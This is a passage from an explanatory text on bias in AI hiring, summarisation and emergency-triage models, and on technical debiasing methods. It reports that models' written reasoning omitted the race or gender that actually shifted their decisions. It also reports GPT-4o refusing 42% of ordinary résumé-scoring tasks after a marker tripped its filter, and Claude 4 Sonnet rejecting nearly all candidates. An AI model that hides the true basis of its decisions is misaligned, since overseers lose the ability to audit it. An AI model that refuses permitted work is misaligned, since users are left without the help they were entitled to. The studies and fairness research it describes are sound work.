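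Large gaps appeared with the same instructions against bias. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 percentage points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no" and the prompt described Meta. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

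Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The comparison is inexact for one model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody under the stricter rule and the researchers had to replace it with an earlier version. They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, but deleting the statements made little difference, and they did not find the cause.

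The models responded to signals of race even without names. The researchers removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The two pairs of colleges were similar in region and academic standing. Models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also suggest prestige or a field of study, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

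Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. The researchers searched the written explanations for mentions of race or gender and had another model review them, but found none. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning in these cases also mentioned neither, and discussed only qualifications.

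Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to correct the models from the inside. They ran each model on artificial examples and compared its average internal values for different groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the model's internal space, which they scaled to a length of 1. Call this direction u. For any set of internal values v, the product v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. If b is the midpoint between the averages for the two groups, the correction is

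v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average along the race direction is 3 for white applicants and −1 for Black applicants. The midpoint is 1, and the correction sets everyone's value to 1 without changing the other directions. The researchers made this correction for race and gender at every layer of the network and for every word.

The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.5 points or less for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. The correction also reduced the bias from college membership, although the researchers had found the race direction without using colleges. This is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges and used it, since changing the race information changed the decisions.

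A small gap can still matter to an employer with many applicants. The tests covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, and they left out detailed job descriptions. The correction method requires access to a model's internal values, so the researchers could apply it to four open models but not to the commercial ones. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet has to rely on the developer to correct it.

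### Interviews, scores and salaries

Audits of language models often produce different results about who benefits. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Nearly all the models chose women more often. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 made-up résumés in which leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also reports that Black men faced the most serious discrimination in a simulation of résumé screening. An audit that looked at race and gender only separately could miss the bias against Black men, because an advantage for Black women might offset it.

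The preference for women extends beyond American-style résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese, using the standard Japanese résumé format. On a scale from 1 to 10, candidates with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher than the same candidates with men's names. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the names eliminated almost all of the effect. However, the marker that replaced the names triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused to answer in 42% of cases.

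Salary estimates can favour men even when interview decisions favour women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

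Besides changing the names, titles and pronouns in these versions, the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller test with 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, so a model can put a woman at a disadvantage by responding to how someone has described her.

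### Summaries that change with the name

A recruiter may read a model's summary of a résumé instead of the résumé itself. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million such summaries. The fictitious applicants had work histories built from official American descriptions of 232 jobs. For each combination of résumé and job advertisement, the researchers used eight names, typical of men and women in four racial or ethnic groups.

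Each summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The names barely affected the average length or tone, and the largest difference in length between groups was 0.71 words or punctuation marks per summary. The facts also stayed largely the same. The assessments varied more, mainly in a small share of unusual cases and especially in the three open models.

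To see whether this mattered, the researchers had a language model make simulated hiring decisions from the summaries. The different wording changed some decisions but didn't consistently help or harm any group. Suppose that replacing white-coded names with Black-coded ones turns 5% of applicants from "yes" to "no" and another 5% from "no" to "yes". The selection rates stay equal, so an audit based on the four-fifths rule finds nothing, yet the outcome for one applicant in ten depends on the name. This is unfair to individuals, although it isn't the same as discrimination against a group. Since another model judged the summaries, the study doesn't show how human recruiters would react to them.

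### When a model writes the résumé

Many applicants now use chatbots to write their résumés, which can introduce bias before any employer sees the application. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening of résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. Deleting the name would therefore not have been enough here, although it nearly was with the Japanese résumés.

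The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes figures from Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI researcher not involved in the study. In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7%. Recommended pay differed by an average of 1.6%, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

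These gaps are small compared with real differences in pay, and a single employer's audit might not detect them. If 50% of men passed the screening, 45.2% of women would, an impact ratio of 0.90. As with the pymetrics models, combining different jobs makes the problem harder to see. Carrasco Farré thinks opposite effects in different occupations explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) partly supports this, since it found that models' callback recommendations followed traditional ideas about men's and women's jobs. Opposite effects can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the Japanese study favoured women in both finance and healthcare.

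Instructions again failed to correct the bias reliably. Most of it remained when the models were told to be neutral. Telling them to favour women changed scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Giving the models specific details of an applicant's education and experience reduced the differences in what they wrote, probably because they had less to invent.

In an earlier study in Nature, ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary applicants and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. It also gave the women less experience. When the researchers then asked ChatGPT to assess the résumés, it rated older men highest (Stanford, 2025). ChatGPT had made up the difference in experience that could make those ratings seem fair to an employer.

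### Stereotypes about invented groups

Models can also form associations that were never in their training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills a job with an applicant from one of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. There are four types of job, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

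The researchers measured how strongly players concentrated each group in particular types of job. If p is the share of a group's hires that went to a given type, then

stratification = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p log₂ p).

The result is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types of job, and 2 if each group does only one type. A group split equally between two types contributes 1.

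| Player | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

In most cases the pattern differed from one game to the next, which suggests that the models were responding to early results rather than to the invented names. For example, suppose a player with no prior knowledge estimates a group's chance of success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). An untried group gets an estimate of 1/2. After one Tufa doctor succeeds, the estimate for Tufa doctors rises to 2/3. A player who always chooses the highest estimate will hire another Tufa, and probably another, without ever finding out that the Weki are just as good.

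Newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, so they repeat what worked. Repeating those choices did not make the models less successful in the game, because every choice was equally likely to succeed. An employer who did the same would exclude whole groups because of a few early hires, and would never collect the evidence to correct the mistake.

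Neither having the models reason in writing nor making their answers more random helped much. Lowering everyone's chance of success to 10% made most models try more groups, presumably because they had fewer early successes to repeat. Making diversity an explicit part of the goal was the most reliable remedy. The game gave players almost nothing to judge applicants by except their group, so real résumés might weaken the effect. But a company that lets a model remember its past hires would create the conditions for the effect.

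### Emergency triage by teams of models

In the emergency-medicine experiment described earlier, Wang, Wang and Yang (*Disparity Laundering*, 2026) asked whether several models working together would correct one another's bias. They mainly compared versions that called the patient Black with versions that called the same patient white, so the mere mention of a race cannot explain a difference between them.

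The researchers used 120 cases built from real emergency records. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first judged the case separately, then exchanged views over two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tested five models and four patterns of communication. In one pattern, every copy read all the others' answers, and in another, each copy read only the answer from the copy before it in a chain.

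The bias existed before the copies communicated. Changing the patient's race moved a single model's answer by at least one level on a five-level urgency scale in 6% to 11% of cases. Llama rated the Black patient as more urgent in 99 of these cases and the white patient as more urgent in 11. Discussion did not remove the bias in any of the 20 combinations of model and pattern. The final gaps were between 0.02 and 0.07 levels. A gap of 0.05 would result if one Black patient in 20 moved up a level and nobody else moved.

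The records described identical patients, and emergency departments have limited beds and doctors, so giving one patient more urgent care makes others wait. The more urgent care might offset undertreatment by human staff, but the study gives no evidence that it does. The models were about equally accurate for both races when the researchers compared their answers with the urgency levels that hospital staff had recorded, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the gap.

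Adding an instruction to be fair at the final step barely changed the result. Removing every mention of race from that step's input also barely changed it, because the earlier answers already contained different urgency levels and test orders. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. When the researchers had two of the models explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations from cases with different outcomes mentioned race.

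The researchers then gave each copy a different version of the patient, described as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. When all five could read one another's answers, the gap between the copy that saw a Black patient and the one that saw a white patient shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, the gap did not shrink reliably, and in three models it grew. These percentages measure disagreement among the copies, not a change in the final decision, which could not differ by race because the final step read only the version with no race stated.

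Giving every copy the version without race also reduced the gap to zero, with about the same accuracy. This method is simpler, but it works only if race appears as a word that someone can delete. The study did not test patients whose race was apparent only from a name or a way of speaking.

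## Removing a learned pattern

Developers can easily delete a word from a text, but they can't delete the traces of a hospital in an X-ray or of gender in a writing style in the same way. To stop a model from using such a pattern, they have to change the training data, the training goal or the finished model. None of these changes fixes a bad label, such as the cost of care used as a measure of illness, so developers have to replace the label itself.

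### Rebalancing and invented examples

In the boats and trucks example, the background got a large weight because it matched the label in 95% of the pictures. If a developer rebalances the collection so that half the boats and half the trucks are on water, the background matches the label only half the time. Its log-odds are then log(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the best rule gives it no weight.

Rebalancing a dataset can mean discarding most of it. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 pictures, so a subset with four equal groups can hold only 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. A developer could instead keep every picture and give the rare ones more weight, but each waterbird on land would then have to count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and a network can memorise so few pictures.

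Weighting still helps a good deal. Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples from every group equally often, which has much the same effect as weighting. After careful tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. But it fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on natural language inference, where examples were grouped by their label and whether they contained words such as "never". The network apparently concentrated on one rare group at the expense of the others.

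Rebalancing also requires a record of which group each example belongs to. Many collections have none, so it is tempting to let a model find the exceptions, on the theory that a picture with a misleading background will be difficult to classify. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, examined methods that score examples by difficulty and keep only some of them, usually to save computing time. They measured the bias of a selection by the largest value of

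P(feature | label) / P(feature).

In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, compared with 26% of all birds, a ratio of 3.7. In a balanced dataset, the ratio would be 1. Across ten datasets, selecting the difficult examples for training could lower this ratio, but models trained on the less biased selections were not reliably more accurate on their worst group. Examples can be difficult for many reasons besides a misleading background. Selections that produced similar average accuracy could also differ greatly in worst-group accuracy.

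Developers can also make pictures that the training data lacks. Delzer and Bender describe one way to do this, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. For example, a model that detects smiles may rely on a watermark that is bolder in most pictures of smiling people. An image generator alters a picture of an unsmiling person until the model classifies it as "smiling". If the face now smiles, the model responded to the smile, and the method discards the picture. If only the watermark has become bolder, an expert labels the picture "not smiling" and adds it to the training data.

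This works without group labels, and it can work even if the original collection has no exceptions. But it needs a good image generator and a patient expert. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of every picture, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group's influence depends on its size. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Let θ stand for the network's internal numbers and L_g(θ) for its average error on the training examples in group g. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the θ that gives

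min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ].

Suppose 95% of examples belong to one group and 5% to another. One model gets 2% of the large group and 60% of the small group wrong, an average error of 4.9%. A second model gets 8% and 10% wrong, respectively, an average of 8.1%. Ordinary training selects for low average error, which favors the first model, while worst-group training selects for a low error rate in the worst-performing group, which favors the second.

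In practice, the method gives every group a weight q_g and updates the weights as training proceeds:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1.

The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. A group with large errors gets more weight until the network improves on it. Rebalancing instead fixes the weights in advance based on group size, even though small groups are not always hard to learn.

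The new goal makes little difference if the network is large enough to memorise its training data. Such a network makes almost no errors on that data in any group, so it satisfies both goals. When Sagawa and colleagues trained until this happened, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with either goal. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, switching from ordinary to worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%.

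Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's error, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This gave small groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

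Worst-group training needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model does not need labels for new cases. The labels must record the feature used as a shortcut, such as the background behind each bird, so someone must suspect the shortcut before training. Further experiments suggested that the method tolerates some mistakes in the groups, but it does not protect a group that nobody thought to define.

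### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the features it needs to work without it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image network on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 38.4%. This rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its answer.

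Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps every layer except the last, which it replaces with a new one trained on a small set of pictures with groups of equal size, preferably pictures the network has not seen before. This takes minutes because the last layer only computes a weighted sum. The table compares it with other methods. "Just Train Twice" gives extra weight to the examples that a first network got wrong, so it needs group labels only for choosing its settings.

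| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Training on a balanced subset only | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| Worst-group training | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

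Every remedy with a reported average accuracy lowers it. The average is calculated with the groups as common as in the training data, where the shortcut is usually right, so a model that stops using the shortcut must lose some accuracy. On CelebA the trade looks rather poor if every mistake counts equally. Among 10,000 pictures with the original mix, about 85 show blond men. The new last layer would classify about 75 of them correctly, up from 40, but total mistakes would rise from 470 to 870. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does and to whom. Mistakes about hair colour hardly matter, but mistakes in diagnosis would matter if the small group were patients with an unusual form of a disease.

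Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an image network on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The original network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

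### Subtracting a gender direction

Another way to edit a finished model is to find the direction in its internal values that represents a concept, and subtract it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, did this with word vectors trained on Google News articles. Each vector was a list of 300 numbers. The title is an analogy that the vectors produced. The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and 29 of them were judged to be stereotypes by at least half the raters.

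To find the gender direction, the researchers took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and calculated the main direction that the differences shared. Call it g, scaled to length 1. The correction for a word with vector w is like the one that Karvonen and Marks applied to hiring models, except that it moves every word to zero along this direction instead of to a midpoint:

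w′ = w − (w·g)g.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the first for gender (positive for female) and the second for medical work, so the gender direction g is (1, 0). Let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8) and "surgeon" be (−0.6, 0.8). For "nurse", w·g is 0.6, and subtracting (0.6, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). For "surgeon", w·g is −0.6, and subtracting (−0.6, 0) also leaves (0, 0.8). The two words differed only in gender, so the correction makes them identical. After the correction, real vectors still have 299 other directions in which words can differ.

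Words such as "mother" and "queen" should keep their gender, so Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected only words that are neutral by definition. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. This can destroy useful distinctions, such as the fact that only "grandfather" is also a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation. The researchers therefore offered a milder version as well. They reported that their methods greatly reduced gender bias while keeping the vectors useful.

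Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, replied that most of the bias remained. The example can be extended with a third number that is high for words from contexts where women are common. It might be 0.5 for "nurse" and "receptionist" and −0.5 for "surgeon" and "captain". Subtracting the first number doesn't change the third, so "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist". Anyone who knows that some words used to lean female can identify the others from their neighbours.

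They tested this on vectors corrected by subtraction and on vectors from another method, which confines gender to a single number during training and then drops it. A clustering algorithm divided the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations into two groups without using gender labels. Separately, a classifier learned the original gender associations of 1,000 words and predicted those of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

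| Test | Ordinary vectors | Corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction: clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction: classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Single number dropped: clusters match gender | 100% | 85.6% |
| Single number dropped: classifier | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The result refutes any claim that these vectors are free of gender, but it is weaker evidence of harm. The words were the most strongly gendered ones, and some, such as "breastfeeding", do concern women, so vectors that hid this would have lost part of the word's meaning. Like any probe, the classifier also cannot show that a system built on the vectors uses the information. But Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could easily use it by learning a penalty for some female-associated words and extending it to others.

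### Removing features by inspection

Subtraction requires the developer to name the concept first. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to remove a shortcut by looking at what a classifier used and deciding which parts were irrelevant. They started with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a language model's internal values x as a sum:

x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + error.

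Here b is a constant, each vᵢ is a direction from a large dictionary, and fᵢ is the strength of that direction in a particular text. Most strengths are zero for any given text. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can name, such as words for women, which is rarely true of single units in the original network.

The classifier read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The researchers deliberately trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They then estimated how much the classifier's error would change if each feature fᵢ were set to zero, and selected the 67 features with the largest effect. After looking at the texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. In an optional last step, they trained the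 edited classifier a little more on the same misleading data.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in that column.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
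| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy rose because gender no longer predicted profession in the test data, and the edited classifier nearly equalled one trained on balanced data. Rebalancing and worst-group training could not have helped, since the training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by human judgement also compared well with choosing them automatically. When the researchers used labelled, balanced data to pick the 55 features with the most influence on gender, accuracy was again 88.5%, but only 62.9% in the worst group.

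The model was small, with about 70 million internal numbers, and the researchers had created the shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for in the features. Someone who did not suspect gender might have kept more of those features. The dictionary also leaves 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal values unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that a dictionary trained to capture rarer concepts raised accuracy on the same task by another 1.7%.

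### Keeping the protected attribute

In a simpler model, a remaining bias can be easier to notice and much easier to correct if the developers follow Caruana's advice to keep the protected attribute during training. For example, suppose recruiters scored women 1 point lower than equally qualified men. Half the applicants are women, and 40% of the women but none of the men belong to a women's club, which has nothing to do with merit.

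If a model that adds up its features has gender as an input, the best fit gives gender a weight of −1 and the club a weight of 0. The developer can see the −1 and set it to zero. Without that input, the best fit gives the club a weight of −0.625, because club members scored 1 point lower than men on average, while other applicants, 37.5% of whom are women, scored 0.375 points lower. The bias is now in the weight of a feature that looks harmless, and with dozens of such features it would be spread among them all.

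The edit works this cleanly only if the model is readable and the bias is a fixed penalty. A neural network usually has no single weight to delete. The attribute is still useful, though, because without it a developer can't calculate error rates or selection rates for each group.

Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, an interactive essay with simulated data, keeps a sensitive attribute in the finished model. In its example, an interviewer overrates college applicants from wealthy families but rates the others accurately, and college grades do not depend on income. A model that predicts grades from the rating alone repeats the interviewer's bias. A model that also uses household income learns to correct for that bias, which makes it both fairer and more accurate. The correction depends on the grades being unbiased. If a sexist college had given women lower grades, a model that used gender would learn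 to predict lower grades for women.

The law is an obstacle to both approaches. As Matthews notes, Caruana recognised that Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, might make his approach more difficult, because it restricts collecting and processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. His edited model would at least give the same score to two people who differed only in gender. If the attribute were race or sex, a model like the one in the essay would deliberately give different scores to people who differed only in that attribute. Discrimination law restricts that kind of treatment, even when the purpose is to cancel someone else's bias.

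### When exceptions are scarce

The benchmark results above come from methods that had fairly generous amounts of data. CelebA has 1,387 training pictures of blond men, and researchers choose a method's settings using additional pictures whose groups are known. Delzer and Bender tested several remedies with far less data. In most of their datasets, a misleading feature matched the label in 98% of 1,000 pictures. Each of the two small groups where it didn't match had eight pictures for training and two for choosing settings. An exception was a real collection of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the network had to classify follicles by maturity but tended to rely on their size.

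| Task and misleading feature | Uncorrected | New last layer | Worst-group training | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smile, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

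The figures are worst-group accuracies. Retraining the last layer slightly lowered the figure for blond hair, although the same method had reached 88.3% on the full CelebA collection. The new layer was trained on only eight pictures per group, and the network had already memorised nearly all of them, so there was almost no error left to correct. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, last-layer retraining did better than any other method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to last-layer retraining, because it works best on pictures the network has not seen, and Delzer and Bender had no spare pictures. Their networks also started from random numbers, not from earlier training on a large collection.

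Counterfactual pictures gave the most consistent improvement, but unlike the other methods, this one could draw on knowledge from outside the biased collection, because a network trained on balanced data stood in for the human expert. Bender also helped develop the method. In a second version of the tissue task, with only one small group, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Choosing settings was nearly a matter of luck, because with two pictures in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one picture can decide which version of a model looks best. The researchers also tried to label the groups automatically with SpRAy, the method that clusters explanations, but on blond hair it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. In the smile task, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. On the follicle pictures,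 replacing the true labels with automatic ones reduced the average accuracy across groups after last-layer retraining from 82.7% to 76.1%.

### Corrections that do not travel

A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another, even if developers had plenty of data from the first. In the test at five new hospitals described earlier, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found that fairness corrections often failed, possibly because a correction depends on the conditions where developers made it. Suppose a model at one hospital gives Black patients scores that are 0.1 too high because staff there more often image them with portable machines. Developers subtract 0.1 from those scores, and false alarms become equally common across groups. At a hospital where staff image everyone the same way, the original scores would have been right, so subtracting 0.1 makes the model miss more ill Black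 patients. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore needs to measure the model's errors again for each group of its own patients.
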